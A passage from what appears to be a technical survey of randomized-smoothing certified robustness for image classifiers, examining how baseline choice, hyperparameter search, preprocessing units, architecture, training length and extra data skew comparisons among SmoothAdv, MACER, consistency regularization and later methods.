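| Zhai and colleagues | 17 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Salman and colleagues, summary table | 17 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Salman and colleagues, appendix | 17 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Jeong and Shin | 17.4 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 7.6 |

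The last two rows may come from a single certification run, so they do not count as two confirmations of the higher figures.

The ACR gap of 0.084 is not decisive by itself. The standard error for this network on 500 images is about 0.037, so the gap is a little over two standard errors if only one of the figures is off. The shape of the curve is much stronger evidence. The older and newer rows agree to within a point at all seven radii up to 1.50, so neither set of images was generally harder, but they diverge at larger radii. About 70 of the 500 images in each row have a certified radius of at least 1.50. Of those, 71% are still certified at 2.00 in Jeong and Shin's row, compared with 36% in the row of Zhai and colleagues. The standard error of that 35-point difference is about eight points. Two random subsets would show a difference this large less than once in ten thousand tries.

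Using fewer noisy copies (a smaller n) is a poor explanation for the older row's figures, although it would reduce large radii most and barely change small ones. With n = 1,000 at σ = 1.00, an image needs 957 votes for a radius of 1.50 and 991 for a radius of 2.00. Applying these thresholds to Jeong and Shin's curve would give roughly 12% at 1.50 and 7% at 2.00, where the older row has 14% and 5%. With n = 10,000, the loss at 2.00 would be only about one point. The same table also lists 4% for Gaussian training at σ = 0.50 and radius 1.75, and certifying that radius takes at least about 30,000 copies. A smaller n could therefore explain the older row only if it applied to that row alone.

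The older ACRs also do not match the areas under their own accuracy curves. At σ = 1.00, joining the printed points up to radius 2.25 gives an area of 0.478, already more than the reported ACR of 0.458 without counting anything beyond that radius. The mismatch is clearer at σ = 0.50, where the accuracies imply an ACR of about 0.526, close to Jeong and Shin's 0.525, but the reported value is 0.491. Rounding the accuracies to whole per cents could account for about 0.01. The ACRs in the MACER rows of the same table do match their curves.

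The ACRs and the accuracies in the Gaussian rows probably come from different runs, and possibly from different networks. Zhai and colleagues list the networks as those of Cohen and colleagues, but they also ran Gaussian training themselves, and a result from one of those runs could have ended up in the table. The accuracies past radius 1.50 may have another source, because the CIFAR-10 table that Cohen and colleagues published stops there. Anyone who needed accuracies at larger radii had to read them off a plot, work from logs or certify again. Neither explanation has been confirmed. For a new comparison, it is practical to certify that network again on all 10,000 images, which takes about two days on one GPU.

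### Noisy copies and failure probability

Two papers can use the same weights and the same images and still report different results if they choose a different number of noisy copies n or a different failure probability α. Cohen and colleagues examined the effect of both on ImageNet at σ = 0.25. To vary n, they kept each image's vote proportions fixed and recalculated the bound for larger and smaller totals, without drawing new samples. The resulting curves are close together at small radii and separate as the radius grows, and each drops to zero at the largest radius that its n can certify.

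The formula for the bound shows how large the effect is. CERTIFY subtracts a safety margin from the observed vote share, so an image must be robust at a somewhat larger radius than the one CERTIFY reports. The table gives the radius the observed share would give without this margin, at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

| Radius to certify | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
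| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 0.75 | impossible | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The loss in certified accuracy from using fewer copies depends on how steeply a network's curve falls. The CIFAR-10 network from Gaussian training at σ = 0.25 loses about seven points for every 0.1 of radius between 0.50 and 0.75. Reducing the number of copies from 100,000 to 10,000 would lower its certified accuracy by about one point at radius 0.50 and around five points at 0.75. Reducing it to 1,000 would lower accuracy at radius 0.50 by nearly six points. Networks with many images near the ceiling lose the most, so n can also affect rankings by ACR.

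The number of noisy copies, n, hardly affects accuracy on unaltered images. Cohen and colleagues got 67% on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 with 100,000 copies, and 65% with 100 copies and a simpler procedure that predicts a class without certifying a radius.

The safety margin also explains why α has so little effect. The margin is roughly proportional to a normal quantile, which is 3.09 for α = 0.001 and 2.33 for α = 0.01. Allowing ten times as many false certificates shrinks the margin by only a quarter, while using ten times as many noisy copies shrinks it by about two thirds. At n = 100,000 and σ = 0.25, the looser α lowers the requirement for a radius of 0.50 from 0.507 to 0.505. This raises the certified accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network above by 0.1 to 0.2 points, well below the sampling error of even a full test set.

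## Choosing one baseline from hundreds of released models

Salman and colleagues released hundreds of trained networks, so a researcher who wants to use SmoothAdv as a baseline has to choose one. Two of these networks with the same noise level can differ more in certified robustness than rival training methods do, and the choice can determine whether a new method appears better.

### The SmoothAdv grid

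The networks come from a grid search, with one network trained for every combination of σ and four other settings. The values below are for CIFAR-10.

- **Attack method: PGD or DDN.** The attack method determines how SmoothAdv finds the altered image it trains on. PGD (projected gradient descent) moves the image in the direction that raises the loss fastest and pulls it back if it strays too far from the original. It looks for the worst image within reach. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) looks for the closest image that the classifier gets wrong.
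- **Number of attack steps, T: 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.** More steps make the search more thorough.
- **Attack radius, ε: 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 or 2.0.** This is the largest l2 distance the attack may move the image.
- **Number of noise samples, m: 1, 2, 4 or 8.** The attack averages the network's output over m noisy copies, and the network then trains on the same copies. A larger m gives a better estimate of that average.

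These values give 160 combinations at each noise level and 640 over the four levels in the search, though some are missing from the published tables. Depending on the combination, training takes between 3 and 88 forward and backward passes per image. Each attack step runs the network forward and backward on all m copies, and the weight update does so once more, for a total of m(T + 1) passes.

The ImageNet grid is much smaller. It combines two attacks, one-step PGD and two-step DDN, with four values of ε from 0.5 to 4.0 and uses a single noise sample, which makes eight networks per noise level.

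Some runs in the CIFAR-10 grid went badly. At σ = 0.25, with ten steps and eight noise samples, the networks for ε = 0.25 and ε = 1.0 classify 64% and 62% of unaltered images correctly, while the one for ε = 0.5 reaches 80%. At radius 0.5, both weak networks have lower certified accuracy than one trained with plain Gaussian noise. Someone who picks a setting without checking its results could choose one of the two as a baseline.

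### How the attack radius trades accuracy for robustness

The attack radius has the clearest effect. With a large ε, the network has to predict the same class over a wide region around each training image. For images it gets right, this raises the share of noisy copies it classifies correctly, but it also makes similar classes harder to separate and lowers accuracy. The table shows Salman and colleagues' certified accuracies (%) for CIFAR-10 networks with σ = 0.50, ten PGD steps and one noise sample.

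| ε | r = 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62 | 44 | 27 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 63 | 45 | 31 | 19 | 13 |
| 1.00 | 55 | 45 | 33 | 24 | 18 |
| 2.00 | 49 | 42 | 35 | 26 | 23 |

Raising ε from the smallest value to the largest lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 13 points and raises certified accuracy at radius 1.75 by 13 points. The networks in the last two rows have nearly the same ACR (the area under the certified-accuracy curve), about 0.66, although one is six points more accurate on unaltered images.

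The source table lists these four networks under DDN, but that label is probably wrong. The networks it labels PGD appear again in a later table captioned DDN. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, raising ε from 0.5 to 4.0 lowers the PGD networks' accuracy on unaltered images from 63% to 49%, while the DDN networks stay between 65% and 67%. This difference is expected because DDN searches for the closest misclassified input and rarely needs the full radius. In the CIFAR-10 tables for one noise sample, the pattern is reversed, so the two labels seem to be swapped. It is safer to check any setting chosen from those tables against the released files.

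### How two papers picked their SmoothAdv networks

At each noise level, Zhai and colleagues compared MACER with the released network that had the largest ACR. Ranking the networks this way takes little compute because their certification logs were also released.

Jeong and Shin reported two versions of the baseline, one fixed and one searched. The fixed version uses PGD with ten steps, ε = 1.0 and m = 8 at both σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00. For the searched version, they took one network per noise level from those that Salman and colleagues had classified as their best. At σ = 0.25 they reported only the searched version, because the two were nearly identical. Their supplement lists the searched settings.

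| Data | σ | Attack | Steps | ε | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | PGD | 10 | 1.0 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | PGD | 10 | 2.0 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | PGD | 10 | 2.0 | 2 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | PGD | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | PGD | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |

The two papers' chosen settings differ only on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. Several networks there probably have such similar scores that which one ranks first depends on the choice of test images.

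The searched settings at the two higher noise levels also need fewer passes per training image, 22 compared with 88 for the fixed setting, so their higher ACR does not come from more computation per network. The table compares the two versions on CIFAR-10, using the figures from Jeong and Shin's preprint.

| σ | SmoothAdv version | ACR | r = 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
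| 0.50 | Fixed | 0.689 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 40.6 | 33.6 | 14.0 |
| 0.50 | Searched | 0.717 | 53.1 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 37.2 | 24.0 |
| 1.00 | Fixed | 0.682 | 50.2 | 37.6 | 33.8 | 28.8 | 15.8 |
| 1.00 | Searched | 0.785 | 45.6 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 30.9 | 20.7 |

At σ = 0.50, the searched network loses 11.3 points on unaltered images and gains 10 points at radius 1.75. At σ = 1.00, it loses only 4.6 points on unaltered images and is ahead from radius 0.50 onwards.

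The fixed rows were probably computed on 500 test images rather than the full 10,000, which gives their ACRs a standard error of about 0.03 at σ = 0.50 and 0.04 at σ = 1.00. The ACR gain of 0.028 at σ = 0.50 could therefore be due to chance. The gain of 0.103 at σ = 1.00 is more than two standard errors, and the 11-point loss on unaltered images at σ = 0.50 is about five standard errors.

### How the choice changes the ranking

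The same table includes two SmoothAdv baselines, which shows what a paper could have claimed if it had included only one. The leads below are ACR differences on CIFAR-10, computed from Jeong and Shin's results. Here, consistency regularization is added to Gaussian training, with λ = 20.

| σ | New method | ACR | Lead over fixed SmoothAdv | Lead over searched SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Consistency | 0.737 | +0.048 | +0.020 |
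| 0.50 | MACER | 0.691 | +0.002 | −0.026 |
| 1.00 | Consistency | 0.742 | +0.060 | −0.043 |
| 1.00 | MACER | 0.744 | +0.062 | −0.041 |

At σ = 1.00, both newer methods score well above the fixed baseline and well below the searched one. A paper that included only the fixed baseline could have accurately reported an improvement of about 9% over SmoothAdv. The later version of the consistency loss also falls between the two baselines, with an ACR of 0.756. Consistency regularization beats both baselines only at σ = 0.50.

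The certified accuracies at σ = 1.00 differ just as much. Consistency regularization has lower certified accuracy than the fixed network up to radius 1.00 and higher from 1.25 onward, but lower than the searched network at all ten radii.

A baseline with the highest ACR is not the hardest to beat at every radius, though. At σ = 0.50, MACER's 11-point lead on unaltered images over the searched SmoothAdv network disappears against the fixed one. From radius 0 to 1.75, MACER and the fixed SmoothAdv network never differ by more than two points. MACER's advantage at small radii over "SmoothAdv" is really an advantage over a SmoothAdv network with a large attack radius. For a claim about small radii, a researcher should look for the released network that does best there, and the network with the largest ACR is the wrong choice. (Listing the best network separately for each radius, as Salman and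 colleagues do in their summary table, avoids this problem but creates others.)

### How much picking the maximum flatters the baseline

Each network's test result depends partly on luck, and the network with the highest result has usually had good luck, so its score would tend to fall on new images. Choosing that network as the baseline puts a new method that gets only one attempt at a disadvantage, because the new method has to beat a score that luck has probably raised.

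How large this effect can be depends on the number of candidates. Suppose k networks are equally good and their measured scores differ only through independent, normally distributed errors. The expected excess of the highest score, in standard errors, is then:

| k | 8 | 24 | 100 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

If certified accuracy is near 50% on 500 images, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the highest-scoring of 100 equally good networks would look 5.6 points better than it is. That would be larger than most differences between training methods.

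However, the networks' errors are correlated when all of them are tested on the same images. Only the part of the error specific to each network affects the choice, so the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two networks' errors. Two networks that each score 50% and disagree on 10% of the images have ρ = 0.8, which reduces the excess for 100 networks from 5.6 points to 2.5. With all 10,000 test images, it would be about 0.6 points.

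Even these figures overstate the bias for SmoothAdv, because its networks are not equally good. In the table of attack radii above, the ACR rises from about 0.60 to 0.66 as ε grows. This difference reflects better settings, and chance mainly affects which of the few networks near the top is chosen.

If the SmoothAdv networks that Zhai and colleagues picked at σ = 0.50 and 1.00 had won mainly through luck on a subset of the test images, their ACRs should have fallen when Jeong and Shin certified them on the full test set. The ACR rose by 0.008 at σ = 0.50 and fell by only 0.002 at σ = 1.00. These changes give no sign of a large bias in the baseline's favour, but the evidence is weak because an unusually hard subset could have hidden some of the luck.

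A researcher can avoid this part of the bias by choosing the network on some images and reporting results on others. The usual way is to hold back part of the training data, but if the released networks were trained on all of it, the researcher can split the test set instead. One could rank the networks with the released logs, certify only the top one on images that the logs do not cover, and report that result. This takes no more computation than certifying one network. Splitting the test set doesn't correct for luck in training, because a network that happened to train well stays better on new images. If the old method had a hundred training runs and the new one had a single run, the comparison still favours the old one.

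### How much the new method's tuning flatters it

The same arithmetic applies to the new method, which researchers have a stronger motive to tune. Suppose the two methods are equally good, and a researcher reports the best of ten settings for the new method and a single setting for the old one. With 500 shared images and the same ρ, the new method would come out ahead by about 1.5 points on average. The gap grows if tuning also finds settings that are truly better and nobody tunes the baseline.

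For example, the one-at-a-time sweeps of MACER by Zhai and colleagues cover 24 different networks at σ = 0.25 and 24 at σ = 0.50, and their main table reports the highest ACR at each σ. At σ = 0.50, only six of the 24 MACER networks exceed the ACR of 0.709 that the table lists for SmoothAdv. The results for different weights λ of MACER's radius penalty show that the lead was narrow.

| MACER's λ, σ = 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
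|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR | 0.662 | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.711 |

The reported network has λ = 4. MACER would have tied with SmoothAdv at λ = 2 and lost to it at λ = 8. The ACR also goes up, down and up again as λ increases, which suggests that chance differences between training runs account for some of the peak at 4.

Both sides of that comparison were therefore the best of many candidates. SmoothAdv had up to 160 per noise level and MACER had 24. The difference due to luck alone is smaller than these counts suggest, because the best of 160 equally good networks is expected to score 2.7 standard errors too high, and the best of 24 is expected to score 1.9 too high. The number of candidates matters more for finding settings that are truly better, which also depends on how the settings are varied. Salman and colleagues tried SmoothAdv's settings in combination, whereas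 changing one at a time can miss a good pair.

For consistency regularization, λ is the only setting that matters much, and Jeong and Shin chose it separately for each noise level. On CIFAR-10, they used λ = 20 at σ = 0.25 and reported both 10 and 20 at the higher levels. They don't say how many other values they tried on this dataset. For MNIST at σ = 1.00, their supplement includes a full sweep. The ACR stays between 1.720 and 1.740 for every λ from 5 to 20, and the main MNIST table uses the best value, λ = 5. Choosing λ carefully within that range adds at most 0.020 to the ACR, so tuning cannot explain the 0.120 lead of consistency regularization over Gaussian training.

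On ImageNet, the comparison instead puts Jeong and Shin's method at a disadvantage. They used λ = 10 throughout, without a search, and compared their method with SmoothAdv networks chosen from eight per noise level. SmoothAdv leads by 0.016 in ACR at σ = 0.50 and by 0.032 at σ = 1.00. With 500 images, the standard error of an ACR at σ = 0.50 is about 0.04. If the eight networks were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, picking the best would add about 0.025 to SmoothAdv's ACR, more than its lead at σ = 0.50. The eight are not equally good, so the real bias is smaller, but that lead is still too small to show that SmoothAdv is better on ImageNet.

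When a researcher adds a new loss term to a baseline that was tuned by a search, the new method benefits from that search too. Jeong and Shin took the best SmoothAdv settings at σ = 1.00, added consistency regularization with λ = 2, and raised the ACR from 0.785 to 0.799. Setting λ to zero recovers SmoothAdv, so a search over λ that includes zero cannot make the result worse, apart from chance in training. A fairer test would also give SmoothAdv the extra runs, for example at attack radii between 1.0 and 2.0, which the grid skips.

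A fair search budget depends on the purpose of the comparison. Finding which method can reach the highest ACR requires searching both until further runs stop helping, and the best released SmoothAdv network is then the right baseline. But a network from a search of hundreds is a misleading baseline for someone with one GPU and a week, who wants to know which method does best after a few attempts. By Jeong and Shin's timings, one SmoothAdv run takes as long as two or three runs with consistency regularization, so equal GPU time would allow more values of λ than SmoothAdv settings. Their fixed row is closer to what this person would get from SmoothAdv, and it is useful to have both rows in the table.

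### Settings do not carry over to other architectures

Someone using a different architecture cannot load the released weights but might reuse the settings to train a new model. Jeong and Shin tried this on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50 with ResNet-20, a much shallower version of the release's ResNet-110, and DenseNet-40, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly. The table gives the ACRs.

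| Architecture | SmoothAdv, fixed | SmoothAdv, best for ResNet-110 | Consistency, λ = 20 | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.689 | 0.717 | 0.737 | 0.691 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.692 | 0.682 | 0.699 | 0.661 |
| DenseNet-40 | 0.671 | 0.659 | 0.679 | 0.641 |

The best settings from the ResNet-110 search do worse than the fixed setting on both smaller networks. The drops of 0.010 and 0.012 are small and come from single training runs, but they are consistent, and the underlying certified accuracies show a clear pattern.

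| Architecture | Change at r = 0 | Change at r = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | −11.3 | +10.0 |
| ResNet-20 | −12.2 | +8.1 |
| DenseNet-40 | −12.2 | +7.8 |

These are changes in percentage points when moving from the fixed to the searched settings. In every case, the searched settings lower accuracy on unaltered images and raise it at large radii. On the smaller networks, the loss is slightly larger and the gain is smaller, so the ACR falls. One possible reason is that a small network has less capacity to stay constant over the wide regions that ε = 2.0 requires. But the searched settings also reduce the number of noise samples from eight to two, and no one has separated the two effects.

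The choice of settings also affects the comparison between methods. Copying the winning SmoothAdv settings from ResNet-110 to another architecture weakens the baseline while making it look well tuned. On ResNet-20, consistency regularization leads SmoothAdv by 0.017 with the copied settings, but by only 0.007 with the fixed setting. On DenseNet-40, the leads are 0.020 and 0.008.

Jeong and Shin conclude that λ = 20 transfers well, since it gives the highest ACR on all three architectures. That is fair, but they report no other λ for the smaller networks, so it is unknown whether 20 is the best value there. They also give no new SmoothAdv search on those networks, and such a search could easily erase their method's lead of 0.007 or 0.008. MACER matches fixed SmoothAdv on ResNet-110 but falls 0.03 behind it on both smaller networks. Zhai and colleagues had tuned MACER on ResNet-110, so this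 may be another case of settings that do not transfer, or the method may need a larger network.

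## Training recipe, architecture and data behind the weights

Tables of certified accuracy usually label each row with a training method, but a checkpoint also depends on the architecture, number of epochs, dataset and image preprocessing. If two checkpoints differ in these as well, the better score may have little to do with the training method, even when certification uses the same test images for both.

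### Preprocessing changes the unit of distance

Image classifiers usually work on standardised pixels. For each colour channel, the software subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation s:

z = (x − μ)/s, so ‖z′ − z‖ = ‖x′ − x‖/s.

Subtracting the mean doesn't change the distance between two images, but dividing by the standard deviation, s, increases it. On CIFAR-10, s is about 0.2, so two images 1.0 apart in ordinary pixel units are about 5 apart after standardising. Readers therefore need to know which unit a certified radius is in to interpret it.

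Cohen and colleagues add the noise first and then standardise the images in the network's first layer, so that σ and the certified radius are both in ordinary pixel units. Salman and colleagues did the same for SmoothAdv. Anyone who re-certifies these checkpoints should feed them raw pixels between 0 and 1, because standardising the images beforehand would apply the step twice.

Noise added after standardising also gives a valid certificate, but the certified radius is in standardised units. At σ = 0.50, this noise is only about 0.10 in pixel units, and the largest certifiable radius of 1.91 converts to about 0.38. Reporting the radii without converting them would overstate them fivefold, which would look like a big improvement in robustness. Because the standard deviation s differs between channels, a sphere in standardised units becomes an ellipsoid in pixel units, and the safe pixel radius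 is the standardised radius multiplied by the smallest s.

The problem arose when Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with three older approaches, using networks that the inventors had provided. Wong and colleagues bound a network's worst-case output by solving a relaxed optimisation problem. Tsuzuku and colleagues limit how fast the output can change with the input. Zhang and colleagues follow the range of possible values through the network layer by layer. All three networks required images prepared in a particular way.

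For each comparison, Cohen and colleagues preprocessed the images as the baseline required, then added their own noise, and reported both methods' radii in the baseline's units without converting any distances. The two curves in each comparison are therefore on the same scale. The last two columns below give the settings in pixel units, converted using the preprocessing described in Cohen and colleagues' appendix.

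| Baseline | Data | Preprocessing | Smoothing σ | σ in pixel units | Radius 1.0 in pixel units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong | CIFAR-10 | subtract means, divide by 0.225 | 0.6 | 0.135 | 0.225 |
| Tsuzuku | SVHN (house numbers) | scale to 0–1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Zhang | CIFAR-10 | subtract 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

A number copied from the Wong row could easily mislead, because a radius of 1.0 in that comparison is 0.225 in the units of the main CIFAR-10 results. The two sets of curves therefore cannot go on the same plot. The three released Wong networks have training radii of 0.157, 0.628 and 2.51, which convert to 9, 36 and 144 brightness steps out of 255 when multiplied by 0.225.

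The Zhang row is puzzling because Cohen and colleagues warn that the radii in this comparison are not comparable with their other CIFAR-10 radii, yet subtracting 0.5 does not change distances. A σ of 1.2 would also be more noise than they used elsewhere on CIFAR-10. The description may omit a rescaling step, so it is safer not to reuse these radii.

### Architecture

Cohen and colleagues compared the largest network that Wong and colleagues had released, a small residual network, with smoothed versions of two base classifiers of their own. One base classifier had 110 layers. The other had the same small architecture as the Wong network, a control that few later papers have matched.

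The 110-layer smoothed network had higher certified accuracy than the Wong networks at every radius, whichever of the three training radii they used. This comparison alone could not separate the effect of the method from that of network size. With the small architecture, smoothing still had higher certified accuracy at most radii, so the method is enough to explain its advantage there. At the smallest radii, smoothing needed the larger network to do better. Cohen and colleagues attribute the small smoothed network's success to a side effect of the Wong training method, which regularises so strongly that many of the network's filters become zero.

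It is unclear which network the control used. The main text describes a small network and a 110-layer one, but the appendix lists only a 20-layer base classifier for this comparison. Anyone repeating the control would have to check the code.

The other two comparisons have no such control. Cohen and colleagues compared a smoothed 20-layer residual network with a 16-layer residual network from Tsuzuku and colleagues and a plain seven-layer network from Zhang and colleagues. They acknowledge that their base classifiers were larger. The Zhang network also had no robust training, because that work was about certifying ordinary networks. Smoothing's lead over that network reflects differences in certificate, training method and architecture.

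The 110-layer result is still fair, because being able to use a large network is one of the main attractions of smoothing. The older certificates become very loose or take too much computation on networks that large. Readers can use the small network's result to compare the methods at equal size, and the 110-layer result to see what smoothing makes possible.

Gaussian training, SmoothAdv, MACER and consistency regularization mostly share their architectures, so comparisons among them largely avoid the problem of mismatched architectures. Comparisons with newer work do not. For example, *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a 152-layer residual network and replaces its normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals.

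Replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation matters more than the added depth. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of clean and noisy ImageNet pictures, then fine-tuned them on clean CIFAR-10 images. Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 12.3% with batch normalisation, the usual choice in residual networks, and 71.4% with layer normalisation. Both networks classified about 98% of clean images correctly.

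Their explanation is that batch normalisation computes its scaling statistics from many images at once, so fine-tuning on clean images shifts them and the network loses its ability to handle noise. Layer normalisation avoids the shift because it uses each image separately. Retraining this method in the standard 110-layer network to equalise the architecture would probably produce a useless baseline.

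### Training length

MACER's published CIFAR-10 networks trained for 440 epochs, and SmoothAdv's for 150. To address the possible objection that MACER's lead came from longer training, Zhai and colleagues retrained it for 150 epochs at two noise levels. They moved the learning-rate drops to epochs 60 and 120 and kept the other hyperparameters unchanged.

The table gives their results and estimates the computation as the number of forward and backward passes for each training image over the whole run. MACER needs 16 passes per epoch, one for each noisy copy, and SmoothAdv needs 88 or 22, depending on its settings.

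| σ | Network | Epochs | Passes per training image | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 150 | 13,200 | 0.538 |
| 0.25 | MACER | 150 | 2,400 | 0.531 |
| 0.25 | MACER | 440 | 7,040 | 0.556 |
| 0.50 | SmoothAdv | 150 | 3,300 | 0.709 |
| 0.50 | MACER | 150 | 2,400 | 0.712 |
| 0.50 | MACER | 440 | 7,040 | 0.726 |

At σ = 0.25, the additional epochs raise MACER's ACR by 0.025, more than its lead over SmoothAdv, so with equal epochs it falls slightly behind. At σ = 0.50, they account for 0.014 of its 0.017 lead. Zhai and colleagues did not repeat the equal-epoch comparison at σ = 1.00. They describe the 150-epoch networks as comparable with SmoothAdv and about four times faster to train, which is a fair reading of these numbers. Their abstract's stronger claim, that MACER performs better than all earlier methods of this kind, depends on the longer runs.

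MACER's ACRs here probably rest on the same 500 consecutive images as its main results. That does little harm to the comparison between the two MACER networks at each noise level, but it does weaken the comparison with SmoothAdv. If the 150-epoch networks lost as much ACR on the full test set as the 440-epoch ones did, they would trail the SmoothAdv figures in the table by about 0.03 at both noise levels. (Jeong and Shin's full-set figure for the 440-epoch network at σ = 0.25 is also 0.531. The match with the 150-epoch figure above is a coincidence.)

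Training for the same number of epochs can also require different amounts of computation. At σ = 0.25, SmoothAdv used nearly twice as many passes as the long MACER run, but at σ = 0.50 it used fewer than half as many. Equalising computation would therefore favour MACER at σ = 0.25 and SmoothAdv at σ = 0.50. The paper does not include the reverse check of training SmoothAdv for 440 epochs, which would show whether SmoothAdv had stopped improving by epoch 150.

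Zhai and colleagues also trained a network with the weight of MACER's defining radius penalty set to zero, but kept the 16 noisy copies per image. At σ = 0.25 this network had an ACR of 0.488, compared with the 0.416 they list for Gaussian training and 0.556 for full MACER, so about half of MACER's apparent gain came without the penalty. The 0.072 gap between this network and Gaussian training is about three standard errors, even if the two figures come from different sets of 500 images. At σ = 0.50, training without the penalty gave an ACR of 0.515, no better than the 0.525 that Jeong and Shin measured for Gaussian training, so there the penalty accounts for nearly all of the gain.

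Other comparisons have the same weakness and no check on it. On ImageNet, MACER was trained for 120 epochs and the methods it was compared with for 90. For SmoothAdv, Salman and colleagues kept the architecture, batch size and learning rate schedule of Gaussian training but changed the number of epochs on CIFAR-10. That change could account for a small part of SmoothAdv's original lead.

### Extra training data

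The effect of extra data is easier to see because Salman and colleagues measured it. They tried two ways of training SmoothAdv models on more than the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set.

The first was pre-training. They trained a network with SmoothAdv on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, replaced its last layer with a new one for ten classes, and trained all the weights on CIFAR-10 for another 30 epochs. The second was self-training on 500,000 unlabelled images. They used an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier to predict a label for each image, then trained with SmoothAdv on a mixture of real and predicted labels. The table shows the best certified accuracy (%) they obtained at each radius.

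| Training data | r = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 29 | 18 |
| With pre-training | 80 | 62 | 52 | 38 | 30 | 19 |
| With unlabelled images | 80 | 63 | 52 | 40 | 29 | 19 |
| With both | 81 | 63 | 52 | 37 | 29 | 18 |

At radius 0.25, either kind of extra data adds seven points, which is as large as many gaps between training methods. The gain falls to about four points at radius 0.75 and to two points or less from radius 1.00 upwards. A gain of two points or less is too small to be clear evidence on a single set of networks. Using both kinds together adds almost nothing over using one.

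A larger search is unlikely to explain the gains from extra data at small radii. The settings listed in the paper allow 640 combinations for training on CIFAR-10 alone, 320 with pre-training and 240 with unlabelled images, so the searches with extra data had fewer combinations that could score well by chance.

Retraining a baseline like this can be harder than downloading one. The 500,000 images were not public when Salman and colleagues wrote their paper, so they got the images and the guessed labels from the researchers who had collected them. Without that access, no one could have reproduced the recipe, even with enough computing time.

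Extra data probably also affects another comparison in the same paper. Salman and colleagues compare their results with certificates for a different threat, in which an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 2/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so all such changes lie within an l2 distance of √3072 × 2/255, or about 0.435. They report 68.2% certified accuracy at that radius. The best earlier result, which also used unlabelled images, was 63.8%, and methods without them reached 50% to 64%.

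They picked the best network at that radius from all those in the paper, including those trained with extra data. Interpolating in the table above gives about 62% for CIFAR-10 alone and 68% with both kinds of extra data. The network they picked was therefore probably trained with extra data, while some of the networks it was compared with were not.

### Which pre-trained rivals belong in the table

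Qiu and colleagues pre-train their network on downsized ImageNet images with many noise levels mixed together, so that it can later be used at several values of σ. They excluded studies that used even larger datasets, such as ImageNet-22K, from their comparison "to ensure fairness". They kept SmoothAdv, which they describe as using two datasets for pre-training, and methods such as MACER and consistency regularization that trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

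This rule favors their method because it excludes competing methods trained on more data but keeps those trained on less. A table should either hold training data fixed, which would require retraining the CIFAR-10-only models, or include every method and list its training data in a column. Their experiments suggest how much this choice matters. The figures are certified accuracies (%) on CIFAR-10.

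| Network of Qiu and colleagues | r = 0.25 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, noise at σ = 0.25 | 59.3 | 26.0 |
| Pre-trained and fine-tuned, noise at σ = 0.25 | 78.6 | 38.5 |
| Pre-trained and fine-tuned, mixed noise | 77.6 | 36.7 |

The first row is close to the 61% and 25% that Cohen and colleagues got from a 110-layer network, so the larger architecture alone brings no visible benefit. Pre-training adds 19 points at radius 0.25. Mixing the noise levels, the paper's new idea, then loses a point. Mixing lets one network replace several and stay accurate on clean images, but it does not explain the lead over older methods in certified accuracy.

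Even the size of that lead is doubtful. Qiu and colleagues report 80.1% at radius 0.25, a 5.2-point gain over what they list as the previous best, a SmoothAdv result of 74.9%. But Salman and colleagues had already reported 80% and 81% at this radius with extra data, and the new result is about a point below the higher figure. The listed SmoothAdv result is probably lower because the newer table includes only σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, while the SmoothAdv search also included σ = 0.12, which suits small radii.

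Qiu and colleagues also tried three learning rates for each of their networks and reported the best result. The models in the older rows were tuned too, some of them far more, so this probably matters less than the training data.

### Denoisers and other large off-the-shelf parts

The largest differences in recipe come from systems that assemble existing networks. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) shows how to certify an ordinary classifier without retraining it. Such a classifier does badly on noisy images, so the method puts a denoising network in front of it. Each noisy copy of the image passes through the denoiser and then the classifier, whose prediction counts as one vote. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so it holds for this pair.

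Denoised smoothing was attractive because it left the classifier unchanged, but its early scores were not especially high. In the CIFAR-10 table of Qiu and colleagues, its certified accuracy is 56%, 41%, 28% and 19% at radii 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, between two and five points below Gaussian training at each radius.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, kept the construction and replaced the parts. For the denoiser they used a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. During training it sees images at every level of noise, so it already knows how to clean up an image at whatever level the certificate needs. The procedure for each noisy copy is:

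1. Find the step of the diffusion process whose ratio of noise to image matches σ.
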